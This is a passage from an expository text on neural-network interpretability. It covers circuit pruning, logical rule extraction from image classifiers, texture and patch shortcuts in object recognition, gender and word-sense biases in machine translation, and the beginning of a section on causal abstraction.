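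Other searches found the same pattern. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found that a median of 5 per cent of the connections was enough to reach 85 per cent of the unpruned network's score, and that the best circuits scored almost twice as high as the whole network. The study suggests that pathways for different categories normally inhibit each other. If so, pruning removes competition that the whole network needs to choose among a thousand categories. A circuit's apparent size also depends on how much loss in score the researcher accepts. Andrade (2025) accepted only a small loss, and the resulting circuits had an average sparsity of 45.3 per cent and kept 90.9 per cent of the original score on new images.

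Żukowska and colleagues' results are less vulnerable to this problem because the rest of their network still runs, processing a picture without the object. They also combined the circuits for two categories and found that the combined circuit could tell the categories apart without further training. This is closer to recognition, though choosing between two categories is much easier than choosing among a thousand.

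None of these searches produces a rule that a person could apply. Vi-CD outputs a list of connections without a description of what passes along each one, and to save time it doesn't distinguish which head in a layer receives the information. Suhail and colleagues draw a separate graph of active units for each photograph, but they don't say what the units respond to either.

*Certified Circuits* gets somewhat further by visualising the selected units. For digital watches, the stable units respond to watch faces and dials, while many of the discarded ones respond to hands and wrists. For African crocodiles, the method kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds. These features could sensibly be part of a rule, but the method doesn't show how they combine, as "windows above, wheels below" does for the car. Finding that would require reading the weights between the units, as Olah and colleagues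 did.

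## Logical formulas fitted to image classifiers

People spent many hours working out the rule "windows above, wheels below" from InceptionV1's weights. Rule extraction tries to produce such rules automatically, as formulas that join conditions with AND, OR and NOT.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik converted the weights of small networks into rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, the unit is active". For example, "2 of wheels, windows and headlights" is short for (wheels AND windows) OR (wheels AND headlights) OR (windows AND headlights). M-of-N rules suit networks because a unit also adds up evidence and becomes active when the total is high enough. Other methods fitted a decision tree to the network's outputs without using its weights. Researchers tried these methods on small problems, such as telling three species of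 iris apart from four measurements. On larger networks, they repeatedly found that a rule set that matched the network closely was too long to read.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this trade-off one layer at a time. They turned each input to a unit into a condition ("this activation is above 0.3") and searched for the M-of-N rule that minimised

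L = E + β × C

where E is the share of images on which the rule and the unit disagree. C measures how long the rule becomes when someone writes it out with AND and OR, and β sets how much length counts. For one first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes, the most exact rule was 5-of-13. Written out, that is 1,287 combinations of five conditions each. A 3-of-4 rule needs only four combinations of three, but it made 1.7 times as many errors. A rule with a single condition made five times as many.

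The rules were most accurate in the final layer. In a network for handwritten digits, rules for the output units agreed with them 99.6 per cent of the time, and much shorter rules agreed 98.7 per cent of the time. These figures are less impressive because each rule covers only one of the ten digits, and always predicting "not a seven" would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In hidden layers, some error remained however long the rules became, and rules of moderate length were typically wrong for about 6 per cent of images.

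The 6 per cent error rate applies only when the network supplies the correct inputs to each rule. If rules replaced the whole network, and a final rule had three conditions that each depended on a rule with a 6 per cent error, all three conditions would be right only 83 per cent of the time (0.94³), assuming independent errors. The many other layers in a deep network could add further errors. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining what happens inside a network, but useful for parts of one.

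### Formulas for single units

An M-of-N rule describes a unit in terms of other units, so it is readable only if those units have names. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) instead built formulas from concepts that people had already marked in photographs. Their method extends Network Dissection, which gives each unit a single label.

The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest overlap scores. It joins each of these to further concepts with AND, OR or AND NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats until the formulas contain ten concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 100 squares, of which 30 show tennis courts and 30 show baseball fields, and each concept covers 100 squares. "Tennis court" scores 30/170, or 0.18. "Tennis court OR baseball field" scores 60/240, or 0.25. Using OR to add a third concept that covers 100 other squares,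 where the unit is inactive, would lower the score to 60/340, so the score penalizes adding unrelated concepts.

They applied this to the last 512 convolutional units of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The average overlap score rose by 68 per cent, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, but that is still only about a tenth of full overlap.

Some of the formulas make sense. Unit 106 had the label "bullring", with a score of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included tennis courts, baseball fields, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields. Another formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The pictures for a third, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all contain vertical rails. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search produced an absurd-looking list of objects that have them.

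Other units cannot be interpreted this way. One responded to bookcases and fire stations, and another to badlands, needle-leaf forests and slot machines. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. This kind of judgement tends to favour the formulas, because people can often find something in common among the objects on a list.

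Longer formulas also aren't necessarily more informative. For one unit, "fireplace OR buffet OR pulpit" scored 0.058, and adding seven terms, including microwaves and an exclusion for church interiors, raised the score to only 0.060. Single labels often repeat, with fifteen units labelled "pool table", whereas 97 per cent of the three-concept formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas interpret this uniqueness as specialisation, but part of it must come from the number of formulas available, since there are over a billion ways to choose three concepts in order from 1,105.

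None of these formulas can express where things are, because the search has no ABOVE or BELOW operator, so "windows above, wheels below" would come out as "windows AND wheels" at best. The formulas also describe only the strongest 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) consider them incomplete for this reason, so they divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a separate formula for each.

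### Copy-and-paste images

If a formula correctly describes a unit with a large weight to some scene, then adding an object from the formula to a photograph should make the network more likely to predict that scene. Mu and Andreas tested this with crude photo editing. One unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the prediction to "fire escape", as expected from the formula about vertical rails. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes to "swimming hole", and colouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto".

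A person who knew only the label "clean room unit" would be unlikely to think of an igloo, so these are real predictions from the formulas. But the examples are hand-picked, and the effect depends on the size and position of the pasted object. The igloo worked quite reliably, and the cradle less so.

A pasted igloo affects many units at once, so it is also unclear how much of each change went through the unit being studied. A direct test would hold that unit at its original value while the igloo is in the picture. If the answer went back to "corridor", the unit would be responsible. The blue-water trick also worked on several other scene classifiers, which suggests that they all learned a regularity in the training photographs. The igloo trick didn't, so it probably depends on something particular to this ResNet. Mu and Andreas warn against treating such formulas as causal proof.

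### Fidelity and accuracy

Unlike a formula for a single unit, a rule for a whole class predicts the network's answer. The rule can be scored on fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network, or on accuracy, the share on which it gives the right answer.

In this invented example, a network sorts photographs into dogs and cats. One unit responds to long snouts, one to floppy ears and one to collars. A threshold turns each unit's output into a predicate, which is either true (1) or false (0) of a picture. Rule A is "dog if at least two of the three predicates are true", and Rule B is "dog if the snout is long".

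| Picture | Snout | Ears | Collar | Truth | Network | Rule A | Rule B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labrador | 1 | 1 | 0 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Husky with a collar | 1 | 0 | 1 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Husky without a collar | 1 | 0 | 0 | dog | cat | cat | dog |
| Siamese cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | cat | cat | cat | cat |
| Fold-eared cat with a collar | 0 | 1 | 1 | cat | dog | dog | cat |

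Rule B is right about all five animals but agrees with the network on only three, while Rule A agrees with the network on all five but is right about only three. Rule B is better for sorting pets, but Rule A describes the network better because it reproduces the network's mistakes. A rule with high accuracy and low fidelity may be informative about dogs, but not about the network. The percentages that Odense and d'Avila Garcez report measure fidelity, although their tables call them accuracy.

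### Class rules from the final layer

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, built class rules for modern image classifiers with a method called NeuroLogic. For the class "dog", it looks at the units that feed the output layer and picks those that contribute most to the dog score, on average, over many pictures of dogs. It then gives each unit the threshold t that maximises

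Purity(t) = (share of dogs with activation ≥ t) + (share of other pictures with activation < t)

A perfect threshold scores 2, and one that separates nothing scores 1.

The rule comes from the combinations of predicates that occur. Suppose there are four predicates, and pictures of dogs produce only the patterns 1111, 1110 and 1101. The rule for "dog" is then an OR of three long ANDs, which shortens to "P1 AND P2 AND (P3 OR P4)". A person could read that, but the patterns may not be so tidy. Four predicates allow 16 patterns, and twenty allow more than a million. If nearly every photograph had a different pattern, the rule would be a list of the training examples, and it would not cover a new dog with a new pattern.

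To learn what a predicate stands for, the researchers find the region of a picture where its unit is most active, mask that region and run the picture again. If the predicate changes from true to false, the region supported it. People then look at the regions from many pictures and name what they share. For ResNet, this produced a rule that identifies a dog by its nose, legs and ears.

A class doesn't always have predicates of its own. In a small network that classifies three species of iris, NeuroLogic found five units specific to one species, two to another and none to the third. Geng and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a class by the absence of the others' features. This is efficient and logical, but a rule like "neither of the other two species" gives little description of the flower.

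### How VisionLogic selects its predicates

Some of the same researchers developed the approach further in *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). *VisionLogic* starts from the final layer, which scores every class much as a linear probe scores tags, with a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations of its input units, or features. After the network has answered, say, "fox", *VisionLogic* ranks the features by how much each one added to the fox score. It then resets every class's score to its constant and adds the features back in that order, to the scores of all classes, until "fox" has the highest score. It selects the features added up to that point.

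VisionLogic turns a selected feature into a predicate by setting a separate threshold for each class. The threshold is the feature's lowest activation among the training pictures of that class for which VisionLogic selected it, or the highest if the activations are negative. The table shows the median results for four ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on Transformers.

| Network | Features in final layer | Predicates per class | True per picture | Selected per picture |
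| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 81 | 9 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 95 | 7 | 3 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 133 | 15 | 7 |

These explanations are short. For a typical picture given to ResNet, one of the 2,048 features is enough to reproduce the answer. The thresholds also generalise to new pictures, where 97 to 99 per cent of the selected features that had a predicate satisfied it.

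However, the explanations are short partly because of how VisionLogic builds them. Suppose the ear feature adds 4 to the fox score and 1 to the dog score, while all the other features together add 5 to "fox" and 7 to "dog". The network classifies the image as "fox" by 9 to 8. VisionLogic adds the ears first and stops searching because "fox" already leads by 4 to 1. The resulting explanation is "ears", which omits the remaining evidence that favoured "dog". Pruned image circuits score well for a similar reason.

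Fidelity is also perfect by construction, because the search continues until it reproduces the network's answer. The search ranks features by their contribution to the class the network has already chosen, so nobody could use it to predict that class. Geng and colleagues state that the selections don't assign classes by themselves. In its current form, VisionLogic gives reasons for individual answers in logical terms. Unlike a complete rule for dogs, it has no accuracy of its own to compare with the network's.

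The selections separate features that are present from features that matter. In one ViT class, a predicate was true for 78 per cent of the pictures, but the search selected its feature for only 10 per cent. Someone who judged importance by how often a feature was active would have overrated this one.

### Tying predicates to parts of the picture

VisionLogic finds the visual meaning of a predicate by blurring parts of a picture. The researchers use a heat map to estimate which part activates the feature, then blur a box around it. If the predicate stays true, they enlarge the box and try again. On 100 pictures per network, blurring eventually made 274 of 276 predicates false for ViT and 116 of 129 for ResNet.

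The paper compares the ResNet figure with a baseline of randomly placed boxes of about the same size, which succeeded for 105 of the 129 predicates. The successful guided boxes had a median size of 46 per cent of the picture, compared with 61 per cent for the random ones. Blurring nearly half a photograph will disturb most features wherever the blur falls, so the ResNet result is modest evidence that a predicate refers to a particular part of an animal. The guided boxes for ViT were smaller, at 24 per cent. These results also depend on the threshold, because a feature only just above it can become false after a small drop in activation, even if the blurred region contributed little.

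The names again depend on human judgement. One ResNet feature responded to both fox ears and church tops, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the triangular shape connects them. In ConvNeXt, one feature appeared in explanations for 534 of the 1,000 classes, so it can hardly have a narrow meaning such as "beak".

The researchers also tested whether people could use the explanations, in a study with 465 participants. The participants saw example pictures with the network's answers, some with explanations and some without, and then predicted its answers to new pictures. The results are averages over three sessions.

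| Task | VisionLogic (%) | No explanation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Husky or wolf | 85.3 | 68.2 |
| Otter or beaver | 98.1 | 89.0 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 83.8 | 85.7 |

This comes close to measuring fidelity when a person applies the rule. The participants clearly learned something about the network in the first task. They did no better in the third task, which involved the network's mistakes. Every task offered only two possible answers.

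### Whether the network computes by rules

A network can agree with a short rule on 99 per cent of pictures without following that rule. The dog-and-cat network, for example, could produce exactly the answers in the table without any logic, by adding up three activations between 0 and 1 and answering "dog" if the total exceeds 1.5. With thresholds at 0.5, this matches "at least two of three" whenever every activation is 0 or 1.

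Rule A can disagree with the network when activations are intermediate. If a picture of a dog has activations of 0.8 for the snout and 0.4 each for the ears and collar, the total is 1.6, so the network outputs "dog". Only one predicate is true, so Rule A gives "cat". With activations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0, the total is 1.2, so the network outputs "cat" while Rule A gives "dog". If such pictures are rare in the test set, fidelity will be high even though the rule only approximates a sum.

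Real final layers compute sums of this kind, so a logical formula fitted to one approximates a sum. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the activations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez found that they could shorten rules with less loss in a network whose units use the tanh function, and they suspect the reason is that tanh flattens out near −1 and 1. Using a threshold to convert a unit's activation to true or false loses little if the activation is nearly always close to one of these extremes, and a network made of such units would itself be close to a system of rules.

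Unusual inputs can expose differences between the rules and the network. In a preliminary experiment, Odense and d'Avila Garcez replaced the output layer of their digit network with their most complex rules, and tested both versions on 1,000 digits altered to fool the network. The original network classified none of them correctly, while the version with rules classified 376 correctly. They present this as a possible defence against attacks, which it may be. But the rules also disagreed with the network on at least 37.6 per cent of these images, after matching its output units almost perfectly on ordinary digits, so their fidelity did not generalise to the altered ones.

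The formulas do unevenly on the other tests. They pass the representation test easily, because each predicate is a threshold on an actual activation, and only its name is in doubt. The network certainly uses its final-layer features, since weights connect them directly to the class scores, but it uses the full activation rather than the true-or-false version. Most of the remaining work is on sufficiency. Mu and Andreas left open whether their formulas could replace the units they describe, and with an average overlap of a tenth, it would be surprising if they could. Even if the dog rule predicts every answer, it is incomplete, because "nose", "legs" and "ears" are themselves computed by dozens of layers that no formula describes.

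## Surface cues in object recognition and in translation

The rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted matched their digit network on ordinary digits but not on altered ones. Researchers can run a similar test without extracting rules or looking at the weights. They take two rules that give the same answers on ordinary inputs, build inputs on which the rules differ, and check which rule the network's answers fit. Such tests have often shown that networks give right answers for reasons a person wouldn't expect.

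### A cat with elephant skin

Photographs of cats show both their shape and their fur, so a network that responded only to fur would recognise most of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separated shape from texture with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, producing images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

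They made 1,280 such images from 16 kinds of object, using only source pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 icons. The table covers only answers that matched the shape or the texture. Many images were hard to recognise, and both people and networks sometimes gave answers that matched neither.

| | Chose the shape (%) | Chose the texture (%) |
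| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

Olah and colleagues found a car detector and curve units in GoogLeNet, so a network can evidently have units for shapes and still classify mostly by texture when shape and texture conflict.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether this preference comes from the network's architecture or its training by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised pictures chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. It was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones. The network therefore learned to prefer texture because texture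 was enough for the task.

### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify photographs without access to whole objects. Their BagNets, which are versions of ResNet-50, compute a score for every label from each small square patch of a photograph. They then average each label's scores over all the patches, so a patch's position doesn't affect the result.

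Suppose each wheel in a picture adds 3 to a BagNet's score for "bicycle", a frame adds 2 and a saddle adds 1. (These numbers are invented. A BagNet averages its patch scores, but adding them ranks pictures of the same size in the same order.) A photograph of a bicycle scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 9, while a picture of five loose wheels scores 15. A BagNet can't follow a rule about arrangement, such as "windows above, wheels below", across distances larger than a patch.

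The next table shows how often the right label was among a network's five highest-scoring ones, as measured by Geirhos and colleagues. Each network was tested on the same type of picture it was trained on. With a thousand labels, random guessing would succeed 0.5 per cent of the time.

| Patch size in pixels | Share of the picture (%) | Ordinary photographs (%) | Stylised pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
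| 9 × 9 | 0.2 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| 17 × 17 | 0.6 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| 33 × 33 | 2.2 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| No limit (ResNet-50) | 100 | 92.9 | 79.0 |

A network can therefore classify most ImageNet images without using how the parts fit together into a whole. This information matters much more for the stylised pictures, where small patches contain few useful clues.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches were responsible for an answer. One important clue for the tench, a large fish, was human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers often hold up their catch in photographs. Text was the main clue for book jackets, so the networks confused them with printed T-shirts. In a photograph labelled "cleaver", the edges of sliced cucumber led to the answer "Granny Smith".

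None of this proves that ordinary networks work the same way, since they are free to use arrangement. Brendel and Bethge checked by masking parts of a picture. If a network only adds up local evidence, then for two parts A and B that are far enough apart,

loss(A and B masked) = loss(A masked) + loss(B masked)

where the loss is the drop in the score for the label. In VGG-16, parts more than about 30 pixels apart behaved almost like this. When the researchers scrambled pictures in a way that kept local features but destroyed the overall shape, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts, so "add up the patches" describes them less well.

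### Removing one cue at a time

The claim that convolutional networks prefer texture became very influential, and the mixed images became a standard test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to how the images were made and shown:

- The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose it may have been responding to small shapes.
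- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

A more basic objection is that a conflict test measures which cue a network follows when cues disagree, but the network may also depend heavily on the other cue. Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares. A 3 × 3 grid destroys the overall shape but leaves large pieces intact, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes. A smoothing filter reduced texture while preserving most edges, and conversion to grey removed colour. This table shows the percentage of original accuracy retained by each network and by the group of 20 people.

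| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP's vision Transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

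Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The claim about local shape needs some caution because the treatments were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18 per cent of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52 per cent of the texture. A stronger filter might have done more damage, but it would also have blurred the edges. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet, which may confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

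Comparisons within each column are more reliable because every network saw the same pictures. Better training more than doubled what ResNet-50 retained after the 6 × 6 shuffle, and CLIP came very close to people. The cues a network relies on also depend on its subject matter. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

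The texture claim therefore doesn't hold for convolutional networks in general. The original measurements are still valid for how four networks classified images with conflicting cues, but part of what was counted as texture was local shape. The finding that networks can recognise objects without overall shape is better supported. Even with basic training, ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy when the overall arrangement was gone. People kept nearly all of theirs, so this ability isn't unique to networks, at least for easily recognised pictures.

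The large accuracy losses from the 6 × 6 shuffle are also consistent with the BagNet results. The shuffled squares are about 37 pixels wide, so most 33-pixel patches would cross a cut, and even a network that only added up evidence from patches of that size would lose accuracy.

All the networks in this comparison are much smaller than the general-purpose models that people use to interpret pictures in 2026. CLIP's result suggests that training on pictures and language together encourages networks to use shape more as humans do, but it doesn't establish which cues those newer models rely on.

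### Gender and occupation in translation

Translation networks can take similar shortcuts. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation should use "la doctora". A person would choose the noun's gender by working out whom "her" refers to. A network could instead translate doctors as men and nurses as women, which would often be right by chance.

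*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduces WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences of this type, with equal numbers of stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. A program checked the gender of the translated noun, and its results matched human judgements 87 per cent of the time on average. Google Translate produced the right gender in 53.1 per cent of the sentences in Spanish, 63.6 per cent in French and 39.6 per cent in Italian. Every system did better when the roles matched the stereotype.

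The researchers then added "pretty" before mentions of women and "handsome" before mentions of men. Readers don't need these words to work out whom a pronoun refers to, yet adding them raised Google Translate's accuracy from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent in Spanish and from 37.7 to 48.9 per cent in Russian. In one example, Google Translate rendered a female baker as the masculine "el panadero", but switched to the correct "la panadera" when the sentence described her as pretty. The stereotype linking "pretty" with women had offset the one linking bakers with men.

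### Words that usually appear together

Many errors in word meaning have a similar cause. *Detecting Word Sense Disambiguation Biases in Machine Translation for Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attacks* (Emelin, Titov and Sennrich, 2020) gives the example "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988". Google Translate translated "spring" as "Quelle", a source of water. Without "hot", it correctly translated it as "Frühling", the season.

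Emelin and colleagues suspected that networks choose the meaning whose usual companions are present. To test this, they counted how often each English word occurred in the training data alongside each meaning of an ambiguous noun. The pull of a sentence towards a meaning m is

pull(m) = (1/n) × Σᵢ count(wᵢ, m)

where the sum runs over the n words of the sentence. With invented counts for the example, the calculation looks like this:

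| Word | Count with the season | Count with the water source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| met | 30 | 10 |
| wife | 20 | 5 |
| hot | 10 | 400 |
| Total with "hot" | 60 | 415 |
| Total without "hot" | 50 | 15 |

Dividing by n doesn't change which meaning wins, so the counts predict both of Google Translate's answers.

They scored each real sentence by subtracting the pull towards the right meaning from the strongest pull towards a wrong one. When they compared a sentence that their English-German networks had got wrong with one that the networks had got right, the sentence with the error had the higher score in about 85 per cent of pairs. The best network, a Transformer, chose the right meaning in up to 96 per cent of randomly selected sentences, but in only 77 to 82 per cent of the 3,000 with the highest scores.

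Correlation with errors doesn't show that the companion words cause them, since rare meanings have fewer companion words and are harder to translate anyway. So the researchers changed the sentences by inserting or replacing one adjective. "The driver gets out, opens the boot" was translated correctly, but adding "large" before "boot" changed the translation to "Stiefel", the German word for the footwear. Only 5 to 24 per cent of the most promising changes caused an error of this kind, but that was up to four times the rate for randomly chosen adjectives. People made mistakes on roughly 11 per cent of both the altered sentences and comparable unaltered ones.

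### Trophies and suitcases

Translating some pronouns requires knowledge of the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" is the suitcase. The German pronoun is "sie" for the trophy ("die Trophäe") and "er" for the suitcase ("der Koffer"). For *Wino-X*, Emelin and Sennrich (2021) collected thousands of these sentences in pairs and used translation networks to score two translations that differed only in the pronoun.

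A network that chooses the same pronoun in both versions of a sentence gets one right and one wrong, and so scores 50 per cent. The nine networks scored between 49.6 and 51.1 per cent in German, French and Russian, while bilingual people scored 84 to 88 per cent. The networks' choices partly followed how common each pronoun was in the training data. Blanking out the decisive word ("large" or "small") affected the choice of pronoun hardly more than blanking out other words.

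Voita and colleagues' network usually attended to a pronoun's correct antecedent, but a network can learn which nouns tend to be antecedents without encoding the fact that large things don't fit into small ones.

Reducing the networks' reliance on the shortcut didn't teach them the missing rule. Emelin and Sennrich trained the networks further on balanced examples, which cut the German network's preference for certain genders by 71 per cent, but accuracy rose by at most about three percentage points in any language. Penalising wrong pronouns during this training worked better, but accuracy still reached only 56 per cent in German and 59 per cent in French.

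### The same tests on language models

Most translation systems now use language models, so the scores from 2019 to 2021 are mainly of historical interest, but the shortcuts have not disappeared. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows two translations from September 2025 in which ChatGPT used the Italian feminine "la governante" for a male housekeeper and the masculine "il contadino" for a female farmer, although the pronouns made their genders clear.

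The main experiment tested three language models with 7 billion weights each on the English-Italian version of WinoMT. Besides the usual accuracy, it measured how often a model got both versions of a sentence right, one with "he" and one with "she". A model that always writes the masculine "il contadino" has an accuracy of 50% on these pairs but never gets both versions right.

| Model | Right gender (%) | Right in both versions (%) |
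| --- | --- | --- |
| OPUS-MT (translator) | 42.6 | 6.1 |
| NLLB-200 (translator) | 57.0 | 30.2 |
| mBART (translator) | 60.9 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 36.7 |

TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on multilingual text and translations, but this extra training did not improve results here. TowerInstruct was also trained to follow translation instructions, which roughly tripled the stricter score. It still got both versions right in only slightly more than a third of cases, and the older mBART did slightly better.

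Other studies found similar results. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) adapted the test to translation from German. It covered several systems, including five translation systems and GPT-4o-mini, and found that gender bias persisted in most of them. *Translate With Care* (2025) looked at sentences that gave no reason to choose either gender. Google Translate wrote "he" in 75 per cent of them and "she" in 19 per cent, and GPT-4 also favoured "he".

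Language models appear to do better on word meanings. According to *Inspicio* (2026), a 2025 comparison found that GPT-4o came close to systems built specially to identify word meanings but did worse than expert annotators. Even the best models made mistakes on rare or subtle meanings. In these tests, however, models are asked for the meaning directly, so a model that passes could still pick the wrong word when translating.

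Most of these models are at least a year or two older than the best ones of 2026, so the percentages probably overstate how often current models make such mistakes.

### What the outputs can reveal

A single pair of sentences can refute a rule. For example, changing "he" to "she" often leaves the Italian noun unchanged, so the rule "the noun's gender follows the pronoun" is wrong or incomplete.

It's harder to tell from the outputs what the network does instead. For example, a translator could add up three influences and write the feminine form if the total is above zero. "Doctor" counts −3, "nurse" +3 and "teacher" 0. "Her" counts +2 and "him" −2, and "pretty" counts +2.

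| Person and pronoun | Total | Gender written | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doctor, her | −1 | masculine | no |
| doctor, him | −5 | masculine | yes |
| nurse, her | 5 | feminine | yes |
| nurse, him | 1 | feminine | no |
| teacher, her | 2 | feminine | yes |
| teacher, him | −2 | masculine | yes |
| pretty doctor, her | 1 | feminine | yes |

This translator uses the pronoun in every sentence, but changing the pronoun never changes the gender of the doctor or the nurse, so it gets both versions right for only one occupation in three. Low scores on Manna and colleagues' stricter measure therefore show only that the pronoun often doesn't decide the outcome, though they interpret such scores as a sign that models often don't rely on the pronoun. The model's probabilities would be more informative than its final choice, since they can shift even when that choice stays the same.

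A different translator could give the same first six answers by checking the occupation first and using the pronoun only for occupations without a stereotype. The "pretty doctor" would distinguish the two, but a third procedure could also get that case right. Looking inside the translator can help tell such procedures apart. If a researcher removed the pronoun information from the activations, the total for "doctor, her" would change in the first translator but not in the second.

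A network can also fail a behavioural test even if it contains the relevant information. Like the toy translator with its unit P, the networks that scored 50 per cent on the trophy sentences may represent that large things don't fit into small ones without using that fact to choose the pronoun.

### Shortcuts as rules

All these results are compatible with the view that networks follow human-understandable rules. "Fingers in front of green mean tench" and "doctors are men" are bad rules, but a person can state them and predict the mistakes they cause.

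This reply is right in principle, and BagNets are the best case for it. Their rule for combining patches is exact because Brendel and Bethge built it in. When they reduced each patch's score for a label to a yes or a no, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 per cent with the best thresholds, so counting the yeses for each label works almost as well as the full procedure. But the scores come from a deep network that turns each patch into 2,048 numbers, and nobody has written down how it recognises fingers. The rule also describes ordinary networks only roughly, especially the deeper ones.

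In translation, the rule "choose the meaning with the strongest pull" predicts where errors are more likely, but it describes the networks' behavior poorly. On the 3,000 sentences with the strongest pull toward a wrong meaning, a person following the rule would choose a wrong meaning nearly every time, while the Transformer chose the right one in about four out of five.

Emelin and colleagues also trained a second Transformer on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The word counts were identical, so the rule makes the same predictions for both networks. The sets of altered sentences that caused errors in each network had a Jaccard index of only 0.25 for subtitles and 0.12 for news. Some of the disagreement may come from close decisions that a small difference could change. But if each network does follow a rule based on associations between words, the two rules must differ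 in many details, which we can't determine from the training data alone.

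## When a match between a network and a rule is evidence

To test a rule against a network's activations, a researcher has to decide which activations correspond to which parts of the rule. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to do this, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). It requires an algorithm made up of named variables, with a formula for computing each one from the others, and a map from the network's activations to values of those variables.

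The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

map(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

for every change in an agreed set. Making no change is one of the cases, so the algorithm has to produce the network's ordinary outputs. It also has to predict what the network does when somebody interferes with it, which is a much stricter requirement.

### Swapping a value between two runs

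The usual change is an interchange intervention, which uses activation patching to test the algorithm's prediction of the network's output. The researcher patches only the activations that the map assigns to one variable and makes the matching swap to that variable's value in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (interchange accuracy for short) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

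Suppose a network copies sentences word by word, and a researcher suspects that it follows the rule "count the words, then write that many". The rule has one variable, N, for the number of words read, and the map assigns N to a single unit, U. The researcher saves U's value at the end of a 12-word sentence, gives the network an 8-word sentence, and overwrites U with the saved value before the decoder starts. If the network follows the rule, it will now write 12 words, though the rule doesn't specify which words will fill the extra places. If the network still writes 8, it doesn't use U to decide when to stop. If it writes 10, U has some influence, but so does something else.

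Suppose the researcher tries every swap between sentences of 8, 12 and 20 words:

| Words in the sentence | Length pasted in | Rule predicts | Network writes | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 12 | yes |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 19 | no |
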